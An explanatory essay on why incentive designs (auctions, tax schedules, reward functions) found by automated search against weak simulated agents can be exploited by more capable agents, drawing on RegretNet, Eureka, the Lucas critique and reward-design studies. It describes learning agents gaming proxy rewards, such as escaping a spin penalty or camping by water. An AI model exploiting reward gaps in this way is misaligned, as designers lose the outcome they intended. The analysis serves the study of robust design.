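# Why incentive designs tuned against weaker agents can fail when agents become more capable

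## What does it mean to tune an incentive design against particular agents?

An incentive design is a rule that maps what agents do, or what they report, to what they receive. Examples include a sales bonus, an income tax, an auction, and the scoring function engineers use to train a robot. The designer (economists say "the principal") chooses the rule, and an agent is whoever or whatever responds to it, such as a bidder, a taxpayer, a firm or a computer program. People used to work out such rules by hand, from theory or by trial and error. In 2002 the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed having an algorithm design them, and researchers now let software generate hundreds of candidate rules, test them on simulated agents and keep whichever does best. The simulated agents stand in for the agents who will eventually be subject to the rule, and those agents may be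 much more capable.

### One painting, three envelopes

A mechanism is an incentive design that turns several agents' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. The idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), participants in Hurwicz's scheme send messages, which need not be true, and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every collection of messages.

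*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Whatever the others bid, a bidder can't do better than bidding her true value. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to Ana, and two rivals bid $80 and $60. If she bids $100, she wins, pays $80 and comes out $20 ahead. Bidding $90 or $500 gives the same result, because her bid determines only whether she wins, not what she pays. Bidding $70 loses her the painting. If a rival had bid $120, she would have lost and paid nothing by bidding $100, while a bid of $130 would have won her the painting for $20 more than it is worth to her.

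A design is incentive-compatible if no agent gains by departing from the intended behaviour. In Vickrey's auction, the intended behaviour is truthful bidding. The auction meets the strong version of the condition, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, because bidding truthfully is each bidder's best choice whatever the others do.

Now change one rule, so that the winner pays her own bid. Ana's honest $100 wins her a $100 painting for $100, a gain of zero. A bid of $81 wins the same painting and leaves her $19. That $19 is her regret, the most she could gain by departing from the intended behaviour (with bids in whole dollars). Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, average the quantity over all the values that bidders might have:

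$$\text{regret}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{v_i'} u_i(v_i;(v_i',v_{-i})) - u_i(v_i;(v_i,v_{-i}))\right]$$

Here $v_i$ is bidder $i$'s true value, $v_i'$ a possible lie, $v_{-i}$ the values that the others report, and $u_i$ the bidder's utility. Zero regret means that the auction is incentive-compatible. The "max" ranges over every possible lie, and in all but simple auctions a computer has to find the best one through a procedure called the misreport search.

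For a designer who faces real agents, the useful strategy set is everything those agents can find and do, and it grows with their capability. Game theorists usually include every strategy the rules permit, but a profitable lie doesn't harm the designer until an agent discovers it.

A weaker, Bayesian version of incentive compatibility requires only that honesty give each agent the highest payoff on average, given its beliefs about the others and assuming they are honest. Suppose two bidders' values for an item are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, and the higher bidder wins and pays half of their bid. Against an honest rival, a bidder with value $v$ who bids $r$ wins with probability $r/100$ and then gains $v - r/2$. The product of the two is largest at $r = v$, so honesty is best on average. But suppose Ana values the item at $100 and has worked out that her rival will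 bid $20. An honest bid would cost her $50, while a bid of $21 would cost her $10.50. The rules and the bids open to her are the same as before, and she gains from bidding dishonestly only because she has become better at predicting her rival's bid.

Designers accept the weaker version because it is easier to satisfy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of shared projects such as bridges, where the classic dominant-strategy scheme generally fails to raise exactly what the project costs. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balanced the budget by requiring truthfulness to be optimal only in expectation.

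### Scores instead of prices

When the agent is a single learning program, the incentive design is often just a reward function, which scores what the program does at each step. Reinforcement learning adjusts the program's policy (the rule or trained model that determines what it does) to increase the total score.

Designers rarely train an agent on exactly the outcome they want. Suppose a robot hand has to turn a cube to a given orientation. The true reward, which measures the outcome the designer wants, is 1 if the cube gets there and 0 otherwise. An untrained hand almost never succeeds, so it has nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore train the agent on a proxy reward, which gives partial credit for a smaller angle to the target or for fingertips near the cube. A policy can collect partial credit without ever finishing the job. The gap between proxy and true reward, like the gap between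 a bid and a value in the auction, lets an agent gain from behaviour the designer didn't intend.

### Two nested loops

An automated search runs one loop inside another. The inner loop takes a single candidate design, lets a set of search agents adapt to it, and records what they end up doing. Search agents are the simulated or trained agents whose responses score the candidates. The outer loop measures how well the result suits the designer, alters the design and starts again. In symbols, the search looks for the design $d$ that maximises

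$$W(d, A(d))$$

where $A(d)$ is what the search agents do under $d$, and $W$ is the value of the result to the designer. All the information that the search ever gets about agents enters through $A$.

Dütting and colleagues designed auctions by having a neural network set allocations and prices while an inner search looked for each bidder's most profitable misreport. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) trained a tax-setting planner together with simulated workers who learned to respond to it. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models in both roles. Its hundred workers are all copies of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, each with a different written biography, and each chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. The planner proposes rates for seven tax brackets, waits a "tax year" while the workers adjust, and proposes again. The planner reached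 62% of the best attainable welfare when the year lasted 8 steps and 90% when it lasted 128. Doubling the year again added nothing. The plateau marks the point at which these particular workers stopped finding improvements, and a taxpayer with an accountant might have found more.

Machine-written reward functions follow the same pattern. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reads a description of a robotics task and the simulator's source code, then writes 16 candidate reward functions as short programs. The system trains policies on the candidates and measures their true success at the task. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate, with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 more. Each run has five rounds, and five independent runs produce 400 candidates per task. The best candidates beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks.

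One reward program in the paper is for turning an object to a target orientation. It adds 0.5 times a term for orientation and 0.3 times a term for keeping the fingertips close to the object, then subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for fast spinning. As printed, the penalty is largest just above a speed threshold and shrinks towards zero as the object spins faster. This doesn't affect a learner that never exceeds the threshold, but one that explores more widely can escape the penalty by spinning the object even faster.

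The 83% figure was also measured with a specific learner. For each task, Ma and colleagues trained agents on every final reward using the same algorithm at the same settings, which earlier engineers had tuned to suit the human-written rewards. They note that a reward can perform very differently when those settings change, even if the algorithm stays the same, so a different learner could give a different figure.

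Designers don't use the strongest available agents in the inner loop, mostly because it would take too much compute. The outer loop needs many candidates, and each one needs an agent to try it out. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) found that the average machine-written reward fails, so designers have to run the search repeatedly and keep the best result. Newer systems propose candidates more cleverly. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the proposals as a tree search, and *R^2E* (2026) divides them among parallel specialised roles. But *RF-Agent* lists repeated policy training among its limitations.

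*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces how much agent training the search needs. It searches for rewards to train robots to cross a crowd. It first ranks candidate rewards against recorded trajectories, without a learning agent, which takes minutes of processor time per round. It then trains lightweight policies on the candidates, and runs a few rounds of full training only at the end. This works well by the usual measure. In the harder of two test settings, the resulting robots reached their goal 93.2% of the time, against 86.7% for robots trained on Eureka's rewards. But the search did most of its sifting with weak agents or none.

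### When the stand-in is a replaceable part

In most of these systems, it is hard to tell how much a design depends on the agents used in the search, because nobody replaces them with different ones. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) makes that replacement possible. Its method starts with a neural network already trained to predict a correlated equilibrium in two-player games with up to sixteen actions each. A correlated equilibrium here is a joint plan under which no player gains more than a small tolerance (0.01) by switching to another action after hearing her own part. A second network proposes contracts or taxes. Because the predictor is differentiable, the search can calculate how a slightly higher payment would change the predicted behaviour and use that slope to improve the contracts.

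The paper illustrates the contract problem with a father who wants a Christmas tree put up. He cannot see which of his two children helped, so the payments he promises can depend only on how the tree turns out. On randomly generated problems like this, with outcomes worth between −5 and 5 to the payer, the learned contracts raised the payer's result by 0.25 on average when the predictor supplied the agents' behaviour. When Thoma and colleagues computed the behaviour with an exact solver instead, the gain fell to 0.05, and the share of contracts that did no harm fell from 79% to 52%. Taxes meant to spread jobs better across machines also lost most of their benefit, cutting the finishing time by 0.339 with the predictor but only 0.096 with the solver. Under a looser notion of equilibrium, in which players commit to the plan before hearing their part, the contracts' gain fell less, from 0.33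 to 0.20.

Thoma and colleagues write that the contract-writing network "may be utilizing inaccuracies" in the predictor. Their caution seems right, because ordinary prediction error would also produce a gap, and the exact solver represents correct play of the same game, not quite a more cunning opponent. Still, a further local search starting from the learned contracts raised the gain under the exact solver from 0.05 to 0.29. Better contracts were therefore close to the learned ones, but the score that guided the original search gave no indication of them.

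### Four ways to be more capable

"More capable" covers several different changes, and a designer has to keep them apart.

An agent can choose better among the same actions. Ana's $21 bid in the half-price auction was always available to her, and she needed only a better forecast to choose it.

An agent can also plan further ahead and accept a loss now for a larger gain later. In *The AI Economist* (2020), an early version of the tax simulation, workers learned to raise and lower their incomes across tax periods to pay less tax. An agent that considers only one period at a time would not find this strategy.

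Coordination is different again, because it can benefit agents when none of them could gain by acting alone. In the earlier second-price auction with bids of $100, $80 and $60, if the $80 bidder agrees not to bid, Ana pays $60 instead of $80, and the two of them can share the $20 she saves. The auction is still incentive-compatible, because the definition covers only deviations by a single agent.

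Finally, agents can gain new actions. The workers in Karten and colleagues' simulation choose only their hours, but real taxpayers can also set up a company, move abroad or hide income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the earlier tax simulation's ranking of tax schedules holds only if people do not respond in ways outside the modelled actions. Agents can also combine actions. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) studies systems that work like a routing app, where each driver reports a destination and receives a route. A driver who must follow the recommended route may gain little by lying about the destination, but one who can ignore the recommendation can use the lie to steer other drivers out of the way. The paper therefore measures lying and disobeying together.

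These abilities can grow independently. A bidding program may calculate the best bid exactly but keep no memory of earlier auctions. Two shopkeepers who are bad at arithmetic can still fix a price if they can talk by telephone. A tax lawyer gives a client new actions without improving the client's foresight. So a design can be safe against growth in one ability and vulnerable to growth in another. For example, a second-price auction for a single painting holds up however clever each bidder is alone, but bidders who can talk to each other can defeat it by colluding.

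A search returns the design $d^*$ that scored best against its search agents, $A$. Suppose $A'$, a set of agents that optimise better, plan further, coordinate or have actions that $A$ lacked, replaces them. The question is whether the intended behaviour is still the most profitable thing that $A'$ can find and, if not, how much the designer loses. Agents can depart from the intended behaviour without the designer losing anything. When Ana shades her bid to $81 in the auction where winners pay what they bid, the seller receives $19 less than if she had bid truthfully, but the painting still goes to the person who values it most, so a designer who cared only about who gets the painting would lose nothing.

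## Why can a design pass every test during the search and still be open to gaming?

A test can catch only the exploits that the search agents are able to find. The definition of regret makes this exact once it includes the strategies it covers. Let $S$ be an agent's strategy set and $s^*$ the intended behaviour, which belongs to $S$. The regret of a design $d$ relative to $S$ is the best gain available within $S$:

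$$\text{regret}_S(d) = \max_{s \in S} u(s; d) - u(s^*; d)$$

Here $u(s; d)$ is the agent's average payoff from strategy $s$ while everyone else behaves as intended. Suppose a stronger agent has every strategy in $S$ and some more. The second term stays the same, and the best payoff from the larger set is at least as high as the best from $S$. So regret can rise when the strategy set grows, but it can't fall.

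Ana again values the painting at $100, the winner pays her own bid, and the best rival bid is $80. A bidding program that tries only her true value and higher bids finds nothing better than bidding $100, so its measured regret is zero. A program that also tries lower bids in steps of $15 finds that bidding $85 gains her $15. One that tries every whole dollar finds that bidding $81 gains her $19. The auction's rules are the same in all three cases. The first program found zero regret only for the bids it tried, but a designer could easily mistake that result for a property of the auction.

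### Why the winning design is especially suspect

Any set of search agents will miss some exploits. The search makes this worse because it keeps only the design that scores best. Suppose it keeps the highest-value design whose measured regret is below a limit. Design A is worth 10 to the designer, with a regret of 0 against the search agents and 3 against stronger ones. Design B is worth 8, with a regret of 0 against both. Both designs pass, and the search picks A. If the designer loses the 3 that stronger agents gain, A is worth only 7 to the designer, less than B.

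The effect grows with the size of the search. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate designs, of which 100 are sound and 900 have an exploit. The values of the sound designs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, and those of the flawed ones, before anyone exploits them, between 0 and 10. The search agents catch 99% of the flawed designs, regardless of value, so nine pass, and only 8% of the designs that pass are flawed. But the chance that at least one of those nine is worth more than 8, and so beats every sound design, is $1 - 0.8^9$, or 87%. With 10,000 candidates, 90 flawed designs pass and one of them is almost certain to win, although flawed designs are still only 8% of those that pass.

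This calculation assumes that flawed designs tend to look more valuable. If flawed and sound designs both had values between 0 and 10, the winner would be flawed only 8% of the time. The assumption is plausible because incentive compatibility is a constraint, and meeting it usually means giving up some value. Ana's seller would receive $100 from honest bidders in the auction where winners pay their own bids, but only $80 in Vickrey's. If the search agents never found a profitable lie, both auctions would show zero regret and the search would choose the first. Against a bidder who finds the $81 bid, the seller loses $19 of the extra $20 that led the search to choose that auction. The seller still earns $1 more than in Vickrey's, so choosing an exploitable design doesn't always backfire.

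### Lucas and the temporary tax credit

Macroeconomists had a similar problem in the 1970s. They estimated equations for consumption, investment and wages from past data, then used those equations to simulate new policies. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such simulations could not show what a new policy would do. The equations summarise people's decision rules, and people choose those rules to suit the policies they expect, so a new policy changes the equations. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

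One of his examples is a tax credit for buying machines. Suppose a machine costs $100, interest is 14% a year and the machine loses 15% of its value to wear each year. Ignoring profit tax, a year's use costs $29, because the firm owes $114 at the end of the year and has a machine worth $85. A permanent 10% credit lowers the cost of a new machine to $90 and the value of the used one to $76.50, so a year's use costs $26.10, a saving of $2.90.

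Suppose instead that the credit is available every other year, and firms know it. In a credit year, a firm buys a machine for $90 and still has one worth $85 afterwards, so a year's use costs $17.60. In a year without the credit, the firm pays the full price and its machine loses value when the credit returns, so a year's use costs $37.50. The credit therefore saves $19.90, about seven times as much as a permanent credit, which is what the standard estimates had assumed every credit to be. Lucas put the ratio at about 4.5 for a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, though he expected a more realistic account of how slowly firms adjust to lower it somewhat.

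Lucas stressed that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of an untried policy. Its forecasts can be accurate for years while policy stays roughly the same. A design's high score against the agents used in the search has the same weakness as evidence of how it will perform with other agents.

The analogy is only partial, because in his examples the policy changes and people are as clever as before, whereas here the design stays fixed and the agents improve. Automated search also avoids the simplest version of the mistake by letting the agents adapt to each candidate design, instead of assuming that they will behave as they did under the last one. But the search still holds their ability to adapt fixed.

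### Truthful as far as the agent knows

Computer scientists later tried to include an agent's limits in the definition of truthfulness. They started from the VCG mechanism, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, which extends Vickrey's auction to more complicated decisions. It chooses the outcome with the highest total declared value and sets payments so that each agent's payoff rises and falls with that total. Honesty is then every agent's best choice, provided the mechanism finds the best outcome. When bidders want many items in different bundles, finding that outcome can take far too long, so a practical mechanism has to use a faster approximate algorithm.

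Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, proved that this shortcut nearly always destroys truthfulness. In auctions of bundles, a VCG-style mechanism with an approximate algorithm can stay truthful only if it sometimes withholds an item from the one bidder who wants it. In their simplest example, the mechanism mistakenly picks the second-highest bidder and charges the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If everyone is honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million, so Alice wants to bid just below Bob. Bob then wants to bid below Alice, and the outcome depends partly on how sophisticated each of them is.

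They proposed a weaker standard based on an agent's "revision function", a possibly incomplete list of situations in which the agent knows of something better to do, given what the others do. An action is feasibly dominant if the agent knows of no situation in which it would rather have done something else, and feasibly truthful if it is also honest. Feasible truthfulness is the same as ordinary dominant-strategy truthfulness when the list is perfect, but otherwise it means only that the agent has zero regret relative to what it can work out.

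Nisan and Ronen then designed a "second chance" mechanism to meet the standard. It relies on the fact that, under VCG payments, an agent's payoff follows the total value, so its only reason to lie is to help the algorithm find a better outcome. Suppose a bidder values a pair of items at $3 million and either one alone at $1 million, and has noticed that the algorithm often does better when she claims to want only the pair. She declares her true values and attaches an appeal, a small program that gives the algorithm the pair-only claim to try as well. The mechanism runs the algorithm on both inputs and keeps whichever outcome has the higher total by the declared values, so she gets the benefit of the pair-only claim without having to lie.

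An agent needs appeals with a time limit of about the same order as the time it spends studying the algorithm. If it also studies the appeals that others might submit, the limit in the proof rises from the order of $n^d$ steps to $n^{2d}$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $d$ measures how thoroughly the agent investigates. With $n = 100$ and $d = 2$, that is an increase from ten thousand steps to a hundred million, ignoring constant factors. An agent that knew enough about the others' appeals might still gain from a false declaration. Nisan and Ronen left that case open, and they had not tested the mechanism on real participants.

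### Exploits that are hard to find

Another approach leaves the exploit in place and relies on nobody being able to compute it. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed this for voting in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989). Earlier theorems had shown that any voting rule meeting some mild conditions will, in some election, reward a voter for misreporting her preferences. The paper examines how much computation it takes to find a misreport that benefits the voter.

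For most familiar voting rules, a voter who knows everyone else's ballot needs little computation to find a ballot that makes her favourite win, if one exists. She puts her favourite first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who can go there without overtaking the favourite. If no remaining candidate can fill the next place, no ballot would have worked. With $n$ candidates, the procedure needs at most about $n^2$ checks.

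The exception Bartholdi and colleagues found is second-order Copeland, and chess federations use close variants of it. A candidate's score is the number of head-to-head contests won minus the number lost, and a tie goes to the candidate whose beaten opponents have the highest total score. Ranking a favourite higher can backfire under this rule, because it adds to the total of any rival who has beaten the favourite. They proved that finding a successful lie is NP-complete, which means that no known method is guaranteed to find one in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the election. A manipulator may have to consider every possible ballot. With ten candidates there are 3,628,800 ballots, which a computer can try one by one, but with twenty there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$.

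NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. It guarantees that some elections are hard to manipulate, but the typical election might still be easy. Nisan and Ronen make this objection, and Bartholdi and colleagues had already conceded it, adding that a good rule of thumb for manipulators would make their result less useful in practice. Bartholdi and colleagues reply that the same limit applies to the earlier theorems, which show that manipulable elections exist but not that they are common. That seems fair as a comparison of theorems, but it is little help to a designer. They also compare the problem to cryptography, where codes should be dependably hard to break, and acknowledge that complexity theory could not guarantee this for voting.

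In an automated search, hard-to-find exploits can even be a disadvantage, because the search may miss them. Search agents that stop after a million steps can't distinguish a design with no exploit from one whose exploit takes a billion steps to find. If the second design is worth more, the search will choose it, and the designer is then relying on every future agent having a similarly small computing budget.

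### Rewards that suit one learner

Reward functions raise a further difficulty because a designer may have good reasons to fit them to a limited agent. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues defined a framework in which the optimal reward is the one that leads a given agent to the best result by the designer's measure. This need not be the reward that states the designer's goal most directly. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued that such rewards, if chosen well, can compensate for an agent's computational limits, and demonstrated this for several common limits.

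An agent that could optimise perfectly would need no such help, because rewarding it for the true objective would already produce the best achievable result. A short-sighted agent may need partial credit like the robot hand's, but an agent that plans further ahead could earn more reward by repeatedly collecting that credit than by finishing the job. The best reward therefore depends on the agent's limits, and a reward that compensates for a limit can fail once the agent no longer has it.

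Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), measured how closely rewards fit particular learners. They used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. After excluding obviously wrong combinations, they had 5,196 reward functions.

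They trained ten agents on each reward, using one simple learning algorithm, and then changed a single setting, such as the discount factor, which controls how much a future reward counts compared with an immediate one. The ranking of the rewards mostly didn't survive the change, as it should have if some rewards were simply better than others. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 scored 0.07. Changing the learning rate instead gave 0.11.

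One reward gave −1 in every state except "neither hungry nor thirsty", which earned 0.1. In 1,000 further trials, its average success over the whole of training was between about 87,000 and 102,000 at a discount factor of 0.8, but between about 5,000 and 20,000 at 0.99, which makes the agent more far-sighted. Because the score covers all of training, the far-sighted agent may have scored lower because it learned too slowly. The result therefore doesn't establish that the agent was gaming the reward, although it resembles a design failing against a better planner.

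Changing the whole algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by people, and in five of the six pairings, their rankings of the rewards agreed at 0.13 or less. One reward scored 232,055 with an algorithm called DDQN and 107 with another called A2C. When they ran that case 30 more times, their range for the DDQN average was about 95,000 to 183,000, well below the first figure. The difference between the algorithms was still significant but smaller, as one would expect of the most extreme result among many, because the selection effect also applies to experimental findings.

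The researchers also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. They counted a person's chosen reward as overfitted if another reward that person had tried and rejected did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. By that measure, 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had overfitted. One person rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. The measure is fairly generous, since a difference with one algorithm was enough, and the paper covers only one small grid world. The algorithms also aren't ordered from weak to strong, so the results show that a reward's score depends heavily on the learner, but not that stronger learners do worse.

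Some of the submitted rewards had a more serious fault. Only 47% of participants wrote a reward whose best policy was the intended one when food and water were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.3 points for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay by the water and drink indefinitely. A poor learner might miss that policy and wander off to eat.

### Is this just distribution shift?

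A sceptic could reply that none of this needs a special theory. Statistical models often fail when conditions differ from their training data, a problem known as distribution shift, and a design that meets new agents looks like another case. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) describes the problem for learned rewards in these terms. A reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with a large regret, meaning a large shortfall in true reward. The paper attributes this mainly to the shift caused by optimising the policy.

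The description is correct, but it leaves out the direction of the shift. Agents move towards a design's gaps because they gain by exploiting them. By contrast, a system trained to recognise road signs in summer may fail in winter, but snow doesn't fall more heavily on the signs the system is worst at recognising. Suppose a tax form mishandles one possible entry in 10,000, and that entry earns the taxpayer an extra $3. If new taxpayers filled in the form at random, the flaw would cost the government an average of three hundredths of a cent per form, but taxpayers who can search through all the entries will cost it $3 every time.

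A low average error is therefore weak reassurance. Collecting more data on how agents have behaved so far may not help, because few of them may have tried the profitable entry. Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low expected error on test data guarantees a low worst-case regret, but a designer can use that result only if the model is accurate enough for the guarantee to apply. Otherwise, a policy can become overoptimised, meaning that its proxy reward keeps rising while its true reward falls.

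The sceptic has a stronger case on the experiments by Booth and colleagues. Much of what they measured probably is ordinary distribution shift, because switching algorithms doesn't steer the new learner towards a reward's flaws. The reward for standing by the water is different, because any agent that optimises well enough to find its flaw has an incentive to exploit it.

The direction of the shift also helps the designer somewhat. Agents have no reason to seek out errors that don't benefit them, so the designer can prioritize the errors that do and look for them with the same kind of search an agent would use.

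## How truthful are auctions designed by neural networks?

Learned auctions allow an unusually direct test of a design against better agents. A researcher can freeze a trained auction, replace the search for profitable misreports with a stronger one, and measure regret again. For the best-known auction networks, the change in measured regret ranges from none to a several-hundredfold increase.

Sellers want such networks because nobody has worked out how to design a revenue-maximising auction for several items in general. The economist Roger Myerson solved the problem for a single item in 1981, but even the case of two bidders and two items is still open.

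### Two networks and a search for lies

Dütting and colleagues built RegretNet to minimise the regret they had defined. Its two neural networks take the same table of bids as input, with one number for each bidder and item. The allocation network outputs each bidder's probability of winning each item, and the remaining probability is the chance that the item goes unsold. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the value her own bids place on her expected winnings.

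Suppose Ana bids 0.8 for a vase and 0.5 for a lamp, and the allocation network gives her the vase for certain and the lamp with probability 0.4. Her bids value her expected winnings at 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so if the payment fraction is 0.7, she pays 0.7. Because the payment is a fraction of this value, an honest bidder can never expect to pay more than her winnings are worth to her. But this structure doesn't ensure that honesty is her best choice, so the training has to do that.

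Training uses 640,000 random sets of bidder values. For each set, the system searches for every bidder's most profitable lie by gradient ascent. It starts from a false bid, calculates how the bidder's profit would change if each number in the bid were slightly higher, and moves the bid a little in the direction that raises profit. It takes 25 of these steps each time it adjusts the networks, and keeps the resulting lies as starting points for the next pass through the data. The estimated regret is the extra profit the bidder gets from the lie compared with bidding truthfully.

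The system then adjusts both networks to reduce

$$-\text{revenue} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\text{regret}_i + \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \text{regret}_i\Big)^2$$

This is the augmented Lagrangian method. $\lambda_i$ is the weight on bidder $i$'s regret, and $\rho$ is the weight on an extra penalty for total regret. Suppose a small change to the networks would raise revenue by 0.010 and one bidder's estimated regret by 0.002. Ignoring the extra penalty, the change is worth making while $\lambda_i$ is below 5. Every 100 adjustments, $\lambda_i$ rises by $\rho$ times the remaining regret, so training favours revenue at first and removes regret later.

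The misreport search represents the bidder, so a better search corresponds to a more capable bidder. If a change to the networks creates a profitable lie that the search doesn't find, the estimated regret from that lie is zero, and the change looks worthwhile at any $\lambda_i$. Training can therefore reduce estimated regret either by making lies unprofitable or by making profitable lies hard for gradient ascent to find.

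Dütting and colleagues tested the finished auctions with a much stronger search than they used in training, taking 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting bids. With two bidders and two items, each worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder, they measured a regret below 0.001 and a revenue of 0.878. They also proved that, with enough training data, low regret on the training values implies low regret on new ones. But the theorem compares exact regrets, which are calculated from the best possible lie in every case, so it does not protect the seller against a bidder who searches better.

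### A better search on the same auctions

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, a January 2026 preprint by You, Zhuang and colleagues, retested several trained auctions. The designers of these auctions had used very different searches for profitable lies. For ALGnet, which trains an auction against a second network that learns to lie, the search used 300 starts and 300 steps. For RegretFormer, which Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues introduced in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), it used a single start and 1,000 steps.

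The searches also differed in their learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the bid. RegretNet and RegretFormer used 0.1, and ALGnet used 0.001. If a bidder's profit rises by 0.5 for each unit added to the bid, 300 steps at ALGnet's rate move the bid by only 0.15. Such a search can run out of steps well before it reaches the best lie.

This seems to have happened with ALGnet. For three bidders and ten items, its search found a regret of 0.00014 after 100 steps, 0.00156 after 300 (the published setting), 0.00389 after 500, 0.00463 after 1,000 and 0.00467 after 2,000. The auction was the same each time, so the 300-step search found only a third of the gain available to a bidder who searched longer. Using 1,000 starts instead of 300 raised the final figure only slightly, to 0.00478, and took 47.6 hours.

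A simple check would have shown that ALGnet's search underestimated regret. For each of the ten items, a computer can try 1,000 possible bids while keeping the bidder's other nine bids honest, then select the lie that gains her the most. This takes 10,000 trials per bidder, whereas trying every combination of ten bids would take $10^{30}$. The bidder's regret is at least the gain from this lie, because she could always choose to lie about just one item. This lower bound averaged 0.00217 for ALGnet, more than the 0.00156 found by its own search, which allowed lies about all ten items at once.

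You et al. use these single-item lies to guide a fuller search. One starting bid combines the best lie for every item, and ten more each contain a single lie. For harder auctions, they add random variations on the combined lie and the honest bid, and some purely random bids. Gradient ascent then improves all the starting bids. On ALGnet, the guided search found a regret of 0.00473 in about 16 minutes, close to the result of the 47.6-hour search. In auctions small enough to check every bid on the grid, it came within about 0.00001 of the exact answer.

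The table gives their results for three of the auction designs. RegretFormer's designer sets a regret budget, which is the maximum regret the auction may have as a share of revenue. The last two rows use budgets of 0.1% and 0.01%.

| Auction | Bidders × items | Regret, original search | Regret, guided search | Ratio | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3 × 10 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 1.0 | 5.54 |
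| ALGnet | 3 × 10 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 3.0 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 3 × 10 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 71 | 6.18 |
| RegretNet | 5 × 10 | 0.00472 | 0.00525 | 1.1 | 6.76 |
| ALGnet | 5 × 10 | 0.00248 | 0.00519 | 2.1 | 6.74 |
| RegretFormer, looser budget | 2 × 2 | 0.00059 | 0.02165 | 37 | 0.902 |
| RegretFormer, tighter budget | 2 × 2 | 0.00004 | 0.01831 | 458 | 0.862 |

If items were worth at most $100 each, regret in the large RegretFormer auction would have risen from 52 cents to $36.58. RegretFormer also had the highest revenue with three bidders and ten items, about 11% above the other two. The auction that looked most valuable also had the largest hidden flaw, as one would expect from a search that keeps the design with the best score. But You and colleagues compared only a few designs, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

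The guided search also changed how the designs compare. With five bidders, ALGnet had seemed to have about half of RegretNet's regret, but under the guided search the two were almost equal. With three bidders, they had looked equally truthful, but the guided search found nearly three times as much regret in ALGnet as in RegretNet. A fourth network, CITransNet, which also uses information about the bidders and items, had a regret of 0.00024 under its own search and 0.00482 under the guided one.

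No search was best on every auction. In the large RegretFormer auction, RegretNet's compute-intensive search found a regret of 0.01059, about 3% of what the guided search found. ALGnet's search, with fewer and much smaller steps, found 0.14402. On RegretNet, the same ALGnet search was the weakest of the three, finding 0.00040 instead of 0.00162. So a designer can't assume that a search using more computing power will find everything that one using less would.

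### How much should a seller worry?

Revenue in these papers is what the auction collects from honest bids. You and colleagues didn't calculate what the seller would receive if bidders submitted the false bids that the guided search found, but one of their smaller results gives a minimum for the seller's loss.

When a bidder lies, the seller can lose much more than the measured regret. With one bidder and two items, RegretFormer collected 0.575 from honest bids under the looser budget, and the guided search found a regret of 0.0017. Theorists have shown that the best truthful auction for this case earns 0.55. If a broker asked the bidder for her true values and then submitted whichever bid profited her most, she would have no reason to mislead the broker. The broker and the auction together would therefore amount to a truthful auction, which can't earn more than 0.55. So when the bidder lies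 as profitably as she can, the seller must lose at least 0.025, about 15 times the gain that the search found for her.

The searches do use information that real bidders usually lack, including every rival's bid and the exact effect of a small change in a bid. A bidder who had to choose one lie without knowing the other bids would usually gain less. But RegretNet and its successors are designed for dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, which requires honesty to be best whatever the others bid, so these searches are the right test of whether they achieve it.

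The RegretFormer network that You and colleagues tested evidently differs from the published one, which may not have been as easy to exploit. For three bidders and ten items, Ivanov and colleagues reported a revenue of 6.121 and a regret of 0.00179. The tested version had a revenue of 6.18 and a regret of 0.00517, even when regret was measured with RegretFormer's original search. The preprint also gives no range across training runs.

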